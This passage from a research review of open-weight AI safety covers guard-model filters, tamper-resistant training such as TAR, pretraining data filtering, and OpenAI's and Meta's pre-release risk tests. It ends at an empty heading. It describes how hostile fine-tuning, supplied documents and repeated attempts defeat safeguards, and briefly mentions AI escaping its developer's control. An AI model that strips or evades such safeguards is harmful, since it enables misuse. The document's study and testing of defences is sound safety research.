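*The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025), an earlier study in the same project, found that capable general models asked whether a request was harmful consistently beat five specialised commercial filters, none of which was good enough for high-stakes use. By 2026 the best guard models had caught up on ordinary content and were faster, but general models were still better at recognising disguised requests. Every filter built to detect jailbreaks flagged, on average, over a quarter of harmless requests phrased like attacks, although for Meta's Prompt Guard 2 that figure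 depended on a test set whose harmless prompts were all variations of one sentence.

*BELLS-O* has two features that raise the filters' scores. First, Waibl and colleagues left out borderline content, where filters make many of their mistakes. Even so, Qwen3Guard labelled a fair number of plainly harmful requests "controversial", and a deployer who allowed requests with that label would catch 82% of the harmful ones instead of 95%. Second, the researchers used a modified Mistral model to write some of the prompts, and in an early run a small Mistral model scored 97%, far ahead of the other systems. After they had another model reword those prompts, the small Mistral model's score fell to 94% and no other system's changed much. They concluded that it had been picking up traces of the related model's style.

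*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guard models on 1,445 prompts, and all of them did worse on 145 new prompts than on published ones. Qwen3Guard fell from 91% correct on published prompts to 34% on new ones, while one version of Granite Guardian lost only 6.5 points. Some models may have done better on the published prompts because they had seen them in training. But the purpose of most new prompts was also better hidden, so the study can't separate the effects of memorisation and difficulty.

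#### When the rules are local

In *BabelSafe*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how filters enforce specific rules. They extracted rules from 17 laws, draft laws and official guidelines, then had language models write requests that broke or respected them, in 13 language settings. The "simple" requests came in closely matched pairs. The example in their instructions to human reviewers pairs a question about how to break into a house without getting caught with one about the legal consequences of doing so. The "refined" requests hid the violation in professional or bureaucratic language.

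| Guard model | Simple violations caught | Harmless simple requests flagged | Refined violations caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 30% | 4% | 16% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 44% | 6% | 4% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, given the rule | 94% | 27% | 72% |

Only gpt-oss-safeguard received the relevant rule, so the comparison between models isn't fair, but it does show why a deployer might want a model that can apply a written rule. A filter trained on violence and crime has no information about what a particular country requires of an AI company. The 27% false-alarm rate is a serious drawback, though. Given the rule, gpt-oss-safeguard often flagged harmless requests that mentioned the same subject.

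Zhao and colleagues used the comparison to promote their own model, BabelGuard, which they had trained on the same rules. The labels came from five AI models, and individual human reviewers agreed with those labels about 82% of the time. Agreement was 73% on models' answers, where gpt-oss-safeguard caught only 44% of violations, so some of its apparent misses may result from debatable labels.

#### Other languages

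The first Llama Guard was trained entirely in English. The Qwen Team says Qwen3Guard supports 119 languages and dialects, but about 95% of its training data is in 13 of them. Calvi and colleagues tested ten guard models on two multilingual datasets. The table gives the models' F1 scores for users' requests.

| Guard model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Indonesian | All other languages outside the main ten |
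|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 88 | 87 | 84 | 79 | 82 |
| Shieldstral | 91 | 84 | 78 | 56 | 69 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 86 | 76 | 75 | 65 | 68 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 57 | 45 | 52 | 43 | 48 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 52 | 44 | 32 | 45 | 33 |

On requests, Shieldstral ties for the best score in English but scores 36 points lower in Indonesian. These are Mistral's own figures, but they are credible on this point because they show a weakness in its product. Shieldstral did far better on models' answers, scoring 94 in Indonesian, so deployers there should check answers as well as requests.

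False alarms also vary by language. *Bielik Guard* (2026), a paper on a Polish guard model, reports that multilingual rivals wrongly flagged about one Polish prompt in six, judged by those rivals' own policies. The model's makers had an interest in that finding, but a filter that blocked one harmless message in six would be unusable in most products. *CultureGuard* (2025) describes Nvidia's attempt to address the problem with training data adapted to nine languages.

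### Why most alarms can be false

A filter can score well in all of these tests even if most of the prompts it flags are harmless. In a hypothetical example, a small company's chatbot receives 10,000 prompts a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its filter catches 90% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flags 2% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
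| Harmless | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 288 alarms are right, or 31%. The filter seems bad because harmful prompts are rare, and flagging a small share of the 9,900 harmless prompts produces more alarms than flagging a large share of the 100 harmful ones. With only ten harmful prompts a day, about 4% of the alarms would be right.

Test scores don't show this because test sets contain so many harmful prompts. The same filter would get an F1 score of 94 on a set where half the prompts were harmful, but 46 on this company's traffic.

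If the chatbot blocks everything the filter flags, it refuses 198 users with innocent questions every day. If an employee instead spends a minute reviewing each alarm, that takes almost five hours a day. A large platform can afford a team for this, but a small deployer will be tempted to turn the filter off, which would also let through the 90 harmful prompts it catches.

A better detection rate would barely help. If the filter caught 99 of the 100 harmful prompts, only a third of its alarms would be correct. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.2% instead would leave about 20 false alarms, and 82% of alarms would be correct. Small deployers should therefore check the false-alarm rate first, and treat a reported rate of zero with some suspicion. Waibl and colleagues recorded no false alarms for Qwen3Guard, but they tested only 300 harmless requests, so the true rate could be up to 1.3%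 within the margin of error. That would still mean 129 false alarms a day in this example.

A small company can also copy OpenAI's arrangement and have a slower model review only the prompts that the fast one flags. Suppose the slower model confirms 90% of the correct alarms and rejects 90% of the false ones. That leaves 81 correct alarms and about 20 false ones, so about four in five are correct. The slower model reviews 288 prompts instead of 10,000, but nine more harmful prompts get through. The real gain would probably be smaller, because two models often misclassify the same prompts.

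Raising the threshold is simpler if the filter gives a score. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) calls the model's score "calibrated", which should mean that about 80% of messages scoring 0.8 break the policy. *Poly-Guard* (2025), an academic test of 19 filters, cautioned that there was no clear evidence that probabilities from models such as Llama Guard and Granite Guardian could be read that way. Even a score calibrated on test data could mislead on traffic where harm is much rarer. The safest course is to label a few hundred of the product's own messages and use them to set the threshold.

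Staff time is a bigger obstacle to using these models than money. In *BELLS-O*, checking 1,000 requests with the larger Qwen3Guard cost about 13 cents when they were processed one at a time, and less than half a cent in batches. Mistral says that Shieldstral runs on a single graphics processor with 16 gigabytes of memory, and TechInformed reports the same of the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard. But Mistral's *Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral* says that developers must host the model themselves, which is a burden for a company without an engineer to spare.

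### How many deployers use them

The case for system-level safety depends on deployers installing filters, but the filters' makers offer very little evidence that deployers do. The Qwen Team calls guard models "widely adopted" without giving a figure. OpenAI and Mistral gave no user counts when they announced their models, nor did Meta when it released its Llama 3.1 tools. The AI Alliance's 2024 survey found members using Granite Guardian and commercial filters, but companies that join an alliance and answer a survey about safety are hardly typical.

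Developers may not know how widely their guard models are used, because a model running on a deployer's own machine sends nothing back to them. Download counts wouldn't show this either, since researchers download the models to test them and one company's copy may protect millions of people. The most useful figure would be the share of cloud customers who turn filters on, which cloud companies could publish.

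### What safety researchers use them for

Safety researchers have objected to the claims made for guard models more than to the models themselves. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* calls systems that supervise a model's inputs and outputs "central to any serious strategy" against misuse. Waibl and colleagues note that a developer can measure its filters to estimate how much misuse will get through, and use that estimate to make a quantitative argument that a service is safe. That argument applies only when a company hosts its model and keeps the filters on, so it doesn't cover downloaded copies.

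Researchers can also test open guard models themselves. For *BELLS-O*, Waibl and colleagues could run Qwen3Guard and Granite Guardian on their own machines, measure the models' speed and cost, and publish the failures without asking permission. They had to leave out the classifiers Anthropic uses to protect its own models because outsiders can't obtain them separately.

Researchers also use guard models to sort answers in experiments, which may produce tens of thousands, far more than people can read. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) used Qwen3Guard to score possible continuations of unfinished answers, which helped the researchers build a filter that forecasts whether an answer is about to become harmful. Guard models can also improve a chatbot's refusals before release. The Qwen Team used its guard model to reward a chatbot for safe answers during training, and reported that the chatbot became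 much safer while remaining helpful.

*To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) tested ShieldGemma on requests for misinformation in eight languages. ShieldGemma flagged 6% of the English requests and none of the Igbo ones. A study that used it to count harmful requests would have found almost none, and a chatbot trained on its labels would have learned to treat nearly all of them as acceptable.

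## 2024 to 2026: attempts at safeguards that survive changes to the weights

A guard model cannot stop someone who chooses not to run it. Since 2024, researchers have tried to build durable safeguards, which are built into the weights and meant to keep working after someone tries to train them away. This work directly addresses the 2024 objection, because a safeguard that nobody could remove would restrain even people who want to remove it. In practice, researchers have the more modest goal of making removal take more time, money or expertise than most attackers have.

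There are two main approaches. One trains a finished model so that later harmful fine-tuning fails. The other leaves dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model has no dangerous knowledge to recover.

### Training a model to resist retraining

In August 2024, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues presented the method TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. Several of them worked at the Center for AI Safety, whose political arm was sponsoring SB 1047 at the time. They thought durable safeguards would help developers as well as regulators, since a developer whose model is easy to adapt for serious harm might be liable for failing to take reasonable care.

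TAR rehearses the attack during training. The researchers took the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and first gave it an ordinary safeguard, which scrambled the model's internal processing of text on a dangerous subject. They then trained it for 750 rounds. Each round has three parts:

1. Fine-tune temporary copies of the model on the dangerous subject for 64 steps, a step being one adjustment of the weights.
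2. Measure how much the copies have learned.
3. Adjust the original model so that the same fine-tuning would teach it less, while preserving its performance on harmless text.

In symbols, the training looks for the weights θ that minimise

λ_TR · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

Here attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack, and E is the average over simulated attacks. L_TR is low when the attacked copy still lacks knowledge of the dangerous subject. L_retain is low when the original model predicts harmless text well and processes it internally much as it did before. The two λs set the relative importance of these goals. For biosecurity, the researchers set λ_TR to 4 and λ_retain to 1. With these values, an adjustment that lowers L_TR by 0.2 and raises L_retain by 0.5 lowers the first term by 0.8 and raises the second by 0.5. The total falls, so the training makes the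 adjustment, and the model becomes more resistant but loses some general ability.

The results depended heavily on how L_TR was defined. When Tamirisa and colleagues rewarded the model for making the attacker's errors as large as possible, it learned to produce huge errors in the first few steps of an attack, after which the attacker recovered. They got better results by rewarding the attacked copy for being as uncertain as possible about the next word, with its probability spread evenly over the options. With this definition, the resistance eventually lasted for the whole simulated attack.

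They tested the result with WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on expert knowledge that is related to weapons work but not itself hazardous. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over as many as 26 fine-tuning attacks. Guessing would score about 25%.

| Subject | No defence | TAR, before attacks | TAR, after attacks | Best earlier method, after attacks | Other subjects: no defence / TAR |
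|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 61.3 | 67.3 / 54.7 |
| Chemical security | 47.8 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 44.3 | 68.2 / 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 41.3 | 68.2 / 60.7 |

Earlier methods had mostly failed under these attacks, but TAR mostly withstood them. The last column shows that models with TAR scored an average of 10.6 percentage points lower in subjects unrelated to the dangerous one, which is a large loss for a developer competing for users. TAR was also weaker against some kinds of fine-tuning that were not used in its training.

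The version of TAR for refusals was less impressive. After hostile fine-tuning, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded 64% of the time, compared with 73% for Llama 3's ordinary refusal training. Most of the attacks in the study ran for only 500 steps. Tamirisa and colleagues set aside attackers who could afford a large share of the original training cost, reasoning that they could train their own model. That's fair, but an attacker could run far more than 500 steps for much less than the cost of training Llama 3.

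### Why small changes to a test reversed its result

Four months later, researchers at Princeton and Google published a re-examination of TAR and RepNoise, an earlier defence that pushes a model's internal representation of harmful material towards random noise. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024, presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2025) tested the models that the two teams had released, mostly with the kinds of attack that the teams said their defences could withstand.

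Their simplest change was to repeat the tests. The RepNoise team's software had used the training examples in the same order each time, so every run gave the same result. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each test five times. At two of the settings they tried, the most harmful of the five runs left the defended model almost as harmful as Llama 2 without RepNoise. For TAR, they repeated three attacks from the original study, two of which had reportedly failed completely. The most successful of five attempts at each attack raised the model's biosecurity score above 60%, close to that of the undefended Llama 3.

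The original figures fell within the range that Qi and colleagues found, but an average or a single run is the wrong measure of a defence against someone who can try again. If an attack works one time in five, a single test will probably show the defence holding, but someone who makes five independent attempts has a 67% chance of breaking it. Anyone with a private copy of the weights can make as many attempts as they like without others noticing the failures.

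Both defences also did worse when Qi and colleagues used different training software, and TAR failed more consistently after a slight change to the training settings. Even without retraining, the first released TAR model's score rose from about 25% to over 45% when the researchers put the test questions in Llama 3's chat format and read its full answers. The model apparently still had much of the knowledge it was supposed to have lost, and the standard test had failed to detect it.

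Tamirisa and colleagues had meanwhile found a mistake in their training data and released a second version, which did not have this problem. But it often produced gibberish when asked harmless questions about biology, such as "What is microbiology?" Qi and colleagues also ran it on a wider set of tests:

| Test | Llama 3 | Llama 3 with TAR, second version |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, multiple choice | 65.7% | 55.0% |
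| School mathematics problems | 74.4% | 4.8% |
| Writing short programs | 54.7% | 21.1% |
| Harmful requests answered (lower is better) | 22.2% | 32.2% |

The original study had measured general ability with the multiple-choice test in the first row, which a model answers by picking letters. The damage appears when the model has to write text. The last row is the most awkward result for a safety measure, because the model became more willing to help with other harmful requests as it learned to forget one dangerous subject.

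Qi and colleagues advise researchers to say exactly which modifications a defence is supposed to withstand, and to test it thoroughly within those limits. They compare this to the rating of safes, where TL-15 certifies that a safe will resist an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. They also recommend varying the wording of test questions, checking for side effects, and working out how a defence functions in order to find its weak points. They still see value in the research, because a safeguard that fails against a determined attacker might survive harmless fine-tuning, which would help deployers who now weaken a model's refusals by accident.

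The criticism seems to have led to a weaker claim. Qi and colleagues quote the TAR study as claiming resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps. A revised version claims resistance to "hundreds" of steps, and its acknowledgements include Qi and several of his co-authors, for useful discussions.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

If later training hides knowledge instead of deleting it, an alternative is to keep that knowledge out of the training data from the start. The UK AI Security Institute and EleutherAI, a non-profit that had taken part in the AI Alliance's safety group, published the main test of this idea in August 2025. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch, changing only the training data, and compared their knowledge of biological threats.

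Their filter has two stages. A program first searches each document for terms that a language model extracted from 24,453 scientific papers on sensitive biology. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the total, stay in. A small classifier then checks the rest and removes those that seem to be about dangerous biology rather than, say, a school lesson on cells. Because the first stage takes so little computing, the whole process used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

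Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and dropped everything the word list caught, which was 8% to 9% of all documents. A milder version used the classifier in the last part of training, which has the best and most specialised text, and removed about 5% of documents there.

The researchers designed their test more carefully than most. They used the biology questions from WMDP but found that always picking the longest answer would score 46%, so they removed questions that other language models could answer from the options alone. They also used a second version that doesn't show the options together, and compared the probability the model assigned to each answer separately. On this version, the filtered models did no better than chance.

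The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models still performed well below the unfiltered one. Defences added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps, so filtering withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning. Harmless fine-tuning didn't restore the knowledge either, although it quickly disabled the post-training defence they used for comparison.

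O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of ability in tests of common sense, reading and general knowledge outside biology, a much better result than TAR's. However, the models were fairly weak and had not been trained to hold a conversation, and standard tests might miss subtler effects of removing a twelfth of the training data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* repeats the tenfold figure but warns that filtering may also affect beneficial abilities.

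#### What filtering cannot do

A model can use information in its prompt that it didn't learn in training. To measure this, O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. With the relevant abstract in the prompt, the filtered models answered well. An attacker who already has the right documents, or connects the model to a search engine, can therefore get round much of the protection. A defence added after training made the models worse at using such documents, so the two kinds of safeguard complement each other. However, no combination the researchers tested withstood retraining and supplied documents together.

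It is unclear how much this matters. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the documents could read them directly, so the model may add little. But experts search the literature much better than novices, and a model trained on biology might likewise be much better at finding and combining papers than one that was not. According to Casper and colleagues, nobody had directly tested this in large models.

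Filtering also appears to work for knowledge but not for behaviour. Other researchers had removed toxic text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad answers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model needs precise facts from a small number of documents to explain a laboratory technique, but needs no special facts to be rude or to agree to a harmful request. If they are right, a filter can't replace refusal training. They also tried teaching models false biology to make the true version harder to learn, but this did not clearly help, and in some cases the models' scores went up.

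O'Brien and colleagues qualify their headline result by noting that, "in absolute terms", 10,000 steps "is not a very large amount". The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and someone who can run it could probably run it for longer. They hope that attackers will struggle to get the data they need. Making the WMDP questions and the accompanying texts cost more than $200,000, and a collection of actually dangerous material would presumably be harder to assemble. This is plausible for a lone amateur, but less convincing for a state or for anyone who can download a collection that somebody else has made.

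### The list of unsolved problems

In March 2026 the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published the survey by Casper and colleagues. The survey's 22 authors include people from both sides of the durability dispute, among them Dan Hendrycks, who helped supervise the work on TAR, and Peter Henderson, who helped lead the re-examination. The survey is less neutral about filtering, since its first two authors also led *Deep Ignorance*.

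Casper and colleagues list 16 open problems in five areas. They exclude external filters such as Llama Guard, which they think are worth releasing but trivial to disable.

| Area | Some of what remains unsolved |
|---|---|
| Training data | Filtering knowledge with good and bad uses, such as hacking; filtering many languages, images and video; predicting whether harmless data can still teach a dangerous ability |
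| Training against tampering | Removing harmful knowledge without damaging the rest; resisting the use of supplied documents |
| Tests of modified models | Agreeing on which modifications to test; testing thousands of models at a reasonable cost |
| Gradual release | Keeping part of a model secret on the developer's server without making it slow or easy to reconstruct |
| Tracing models | Marking weights so that investigators can identify a modified copy |

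Developers of tamper-resistant training methods often report that their defences withstand thousands of examples of hostile fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues write that when other people test them, the best defences last for several hundred steps, and those that last longer tend to damage the model's knowledge and fluency. They aren't sure that anyone can build in enough resistance to create a meaningful barrier. They estimate that even an attack of thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

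Hacking may be the most serious problem for filtering. A developer can remove virology from a general chatbot without disappointing many customers, but a model meant to write and repair software needs some knowledge that also helps attackers, because fixing a flaw and exploiting it both start with finding it. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), which examines removing individual words and phrases instead of whole documents, acknowledges that filtering is hard to get right for such dual-use information, but still calls it the safer option while there are no robust safeguards that developers can add after training.

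### New defences in 2026

Researchers have since tried to improve on both approaches. PATCHER, which a team led from Tsinghua University published in June, is a cheaper relative of TAR. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) explains that TAR has to simulate a new attack for every adjustment it makes, so long attacks become too expensive to rehearse. PATCHER simulates one long attack, records how far and in what direction it moved the weights, and reuses that record for many adjustments. If δ is the recorded movement, training minimises

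α · L(θ + δ) + (1 − α) · L(θ)

where L is low when the model gives safe answers. The first term covers the model after the attack and the second the model before it, and α sets the balance.

The main experiments used a small Alibaba model with 1.5 billion parameters. After one kind of hostile fine-tuning, the model trained with PATCHER answered 18% of the harmful requests in a standard test, compared with 56% for a model with ordinary safety training. Another set of hostile training examples raised those figures to 71% and 76%, so PATCHER offered hardly any defence against them. TAR did worst, at 91% and 97%. PATCHER's developers ran the TAR test on a model TAR was not designed for, but the result fits the pattern that Qi and colleagues had warned about.

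*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), from the Swiss university EPFL, combines filtering with active suppression. The researchers used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed the most medical fifth of a training set. Once every 50 training steps, they adjusted the model's weights to make it worse at predicting some of the removed documents. Afterwards, they measured how many tokens of medical text each model needed to predict medical papers as well as a model trained on the full set.

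| Parameters | Filtering alone | Filtering and suppression | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.39 million tokens | 3 |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.47 million | 4 |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 1.58 million | 14 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 2.09 million | 20 |

The results are encouraging because the advantage grows with model size and general performance barely suffered. In the spirit of the durability study, Glarou and Jaggi also gave the attacker the most effective training settings they could find for each model and averaged over three runs. But two million tokens is only about 0.01% of the data used to train the largest model originally, and the models are far smaller than any that a company would release as its best.

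Filtering held up against 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but in this table it gave way after about 100,000. These results don't contradict each other, because the studies differ in subject, model size and, above all, measurement. One tested models with an exam, and the other measured how well they predicted text. Still, "300 million tokens" shouldn't be quoted as the general strength of filtering.

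Some newer work has a stricter aim. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) studies whether a developer can stop a released model from acquiring a particular ability through later training on new data, even data quite different from what was used to build the defence. Researchers at Anthropic have tried putting selected abilities in separate modules during the original training, so that a developer can withhold them at release. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), they have so far shown this only at small scale.

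Testing has become somewhat more orderly. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026), published in August with Casper among the co-authors, is a shared benchmark for resistance to tampering. A common test would at least make it harder for teams to choose attacks that their own defences can survive.

### What developers have adopted

Academics, non-profits and a government institute did most of this research. Companies that release open-weight models have adopted filtering to some extent. No major developer is known to have released a leading model with tamper-resistant training, which is understandable because TAR made Llama 3 worse at mathematics.

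OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, are the clearest case of adoption. Their documentation, *gpt oss*, reports that OpenAI filtered the training data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", reusing filters it had made for GPT-4o. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), an OpenAI study, adds that the company cut several biology datasets roughly in half. Casper and colleagues read that study as evidence that the filtering was ineffective. This is consistent with *Deep Ignorance*, because a model trained on half of a biology dataset can still learn a lot of biology. It suggests that a developer can truthfully say it filters its data even when the filtering provides little protection.

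Outsiders usually can't tell which kind of filtering a developer has used. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers, including Meta and OpenAI, had mentioned filtering harmful content, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked that it worked. Disclosure had not obviously improved a year later. In July 2026, Thinking Machines Lab, led by Mira Murati, released its first open-weight model, the 975-billion-parameter Inkling. Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, found "almost nothing of interest" in its documentation of the training data. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that the company had used text generated by other open models, including one from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI, in the final phase of training. A developer that does this also has to filter the other models'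 output, or the knowledge it removed from its own data may return.

Two weeks after the release, Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* listed as a research question whether dangerous capabilities "can be decoupled from general intelligence". Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, takes a similar position in the framework it wrote with Concordia AI, a safety organisation. Tse and colleagues call filtering training data one of the most durable defences available and tamper resistance a central open problem. But their example from Z.AI's own practice is the gradual release of GLM-5.3, and they don't mention any filtering of that model's training data.

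Developers have reasons to hesitate about filtering training data. Filtering has to happen before the most expensive part of training, and a company may discover only at the end of a long run that its filter removed too little or too much. The public benefit also depends on what competitors do. If one model lacks knowledge of virology, an attacker can download another of similar ability that has it, so a developer that filters alone pays the full cost of filtering while preventing only part of the harm.

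## 2025 and 2026: testing before release, and promises not to release

Nobody can yet build safeguards that withstand a determined attacker, so a developer can assume they will fail. It removes the safeguards itself, measures what the model can then do, and uses the result to decide whether to publish the weights. OpenAI did this for its gpt-oss models, which it released in August 2025. It conceded the main point of the 2024 objection, that dangerous users won't keep the safeguards, but argued that those users would gain little. Six months earlier, Meta had promised in writing to withhold any model above a certain level of risk.

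### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Developers had usually estimated the danger of an open-weight release by counting how often the model refused harmful requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) objected that this method tests the released version, which a determined attacker would modify first. OpenAI therefore made its own modified versions and kept them private.

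The researchers assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, good infrastructure, specialised data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. Acting as this attacker, they first trained gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models, to stop refusing. Refusals of unsafe requests fell almost to zero, and the model kept its general ability. They then used the company's best in-house methods to train one version to be as good as possible at biology and another at hacking. Both versions could search the web.

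The biology tests covered skills needed to make a weapon, mostly through harmless questions about laboratory work. For comparison, the researchers used a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that did not refuse, and three unmodified open-weight models: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking.

| Test | Task | Modified gpt-oss and o3 | Modified gpt-oss and the open models |
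|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | Multiple-choice questions on know-how that rarely gets written down | One point above o3 | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Find the error in a laboratory procedure | Below o3 | Slightly above R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Write long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | Below o3 | No clear difference from any of the three |
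| TroubleshootingBench | Explain why an unpublished procedure went wrong | Below o3 | Clearly above all of them |

The Gryphon test shows why refusal rates can mislead. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer, but the modified version beat the human experts' score of about 20%. Most of the improvement in biology came from ending the refusals and from web access. The model still scored below the experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even after extra training on that task.

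Hostile training improved hacking much less. Wallace and colleagues used "capture the flag" contests, in which a player breaks into a deliberately flawed system to find a hidden piece of text. On the professional-level challenges, the modified model improved slightly, within the margin of error, but still scored below o3. On five simulated networks, no model succeeded without hints. Most failures occurred because the model managed its time badly, mishandled its tools or gave up on promising approaches too early, problems that had little to do with security. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve three-quarters of them. Making that many attempts would probably expose someone attacking a live system, but would not be a problem for someone looking for flaws in published code on a private machine.

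Outsiders had a limited part in the study. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies risks from biotechnology, worked with OpenAI on four further biology tests. On average, the modified model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than R1-0528 with web access, so these results were a little less reassuring than those from OpenAI's own tests. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late for SecureBio's analysis. The evaluator METR and several other outside experts commented on the study.

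OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group then reviewed the results and concluded that even hostile training with the company's best methods had not brought gpt-oss-120b to "High" capability in biology, chemistry or hacking, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). In biology, High means a model could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI also found that another open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss-120b's level on most of the biology tests. Wallace and colleagues judged that releasing the model might add a small amount of biological risk, and OpenAI released it.

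### How far the test can be trusted

This was much better evidence than a refusal rate. The comparison was also cautious in one respect, because OpenAI modified its own model but not its rivals' models, which probably exaggerated what gpt-oss added.

The larger weakness was the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools and permissions and lets it act as an agent. OpenAI used simple harnesses, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that better ones might have raised the scores. In *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* (2026), Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student in computer science at Cambridge, told Hall that much of the danger lies in this software. People keep improving harnesses after a model's release, so test results from August 2025 are closer to a minimum than a maximum for what the same weights can do a year later.

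In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, also questioned the standard OpenAI had used. They allowed that the method "may seem sensible", but objected that OpenAI had based it on "a moving target", tied it to internal rules and applied it without external oversight. The complaint about oversight is fair, since SecureBio and METR could advise OpenAI but could not block the release. The complaint about a moving target is partly right. A comparison with other open models gets easier to pass every time somebody releases a stronger one, and Wallace and colleagues themselves warned that a series of small steps could lead to a high level of risk. But OpenAI also required the model to stay below High, a limit that doesn't depend on what competitors have released, although OpenAI set it and can change it.

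Staying below High has probably become harder since then. In July 2025, before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI was already treating its closed product ChatGPT Agent as High in biology. If the best open-weight models trailed closed ones by 6 to 12 months, the estimate that Casper and colleagues cited for late 2025, they would have reached a similar level between January and July 2026. A developer that applied OpenAI's test strictly to a leading model today might have to keep the weights private. Wallace and colleagues wrote that even small open models might eventually reach High, and that continued safe releases would then probably require both new methods, such as durable safeguards, and a society better able to withstand attacks.

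Researchers at FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, compared how much dangerous biology information Llama 3 models would provide with and without safeguards. The gap widened as the models grew from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*). Refusals are therefore a weaker guide to the risk of larger models, which makes it more important to test those models without safeguards.

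### Meta's promise of February 2025

Meta published its Frontier AI Framework on 3 February 2025. It had promised at an AI summit in Seoul the previous May to explain how it would handle the most serious risks. In *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025), Meta combined the framework with its usual case for openness, arguing that it learns about risks from outsiders who test its open models.

Meta (2025) began with outcomes it wanted to prevent in cybersecurity and in chemical and biological weapons. One was an AI system breaking into a well-defended corporate network from start to finish without human help. For each outcome, Meta wrote "threat scenarios" describing how someone might use an AI model to bring it about, and it sorted models into levels by how much they would contribute. The table compares the original levels with those in the April 2026 revision.

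| Level | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | The model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, and Meta can't reduce the risk: stop development | Further development could "substantially contribute" to a scenario, or release could uniquely enable one and Meta can't reduce the risk: develop with mitigations |
| High | The model gives significant help towards a scenario but doesn't enable it: do not release | Release could substantially contribute to a scenario: deploy with mitigations |
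| Moderate | The model gives no significant help: release | The model could not substantially contribute: deploy |

This was a real change for a company that had long argued for publishing weights. The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, called Meta's admission that some models may be too dangerous to release "a refreshing concession", though it noted that Meta had already committed in Seoul to setting such limits. The center also found omissions and ambiguities, including that the framework covered only misuse by people and not the risk that an AI system might escape its developer's control.

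The framework also left a great deal to judgement. "Uniquely enable" is a demanding standard, because a model that only matches one already available would hardly meet it. The High level required only significant help, but Meta wrote in a footnote that the science of evaluation was too weak to quantify this. Senior managers would approve the final assessment, and a "leadership team" would approve the release. For any model below the critical level, Meta would weigh the benefits as well as the risks.

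Meta's framework did not oblige it to publish its assessments of models, so outsiders could not check whether it was following its own rules. The Centre for Future Generations complained in *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) that Meta had since released its most advanced series of open models without any public assessment against the framework. Meta may well have done the assessment, but unless a company discloses the risk level it has assigned to a model, outsiders have to take its word that it is withholding the dangerous ones.

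### The revision of April 2026

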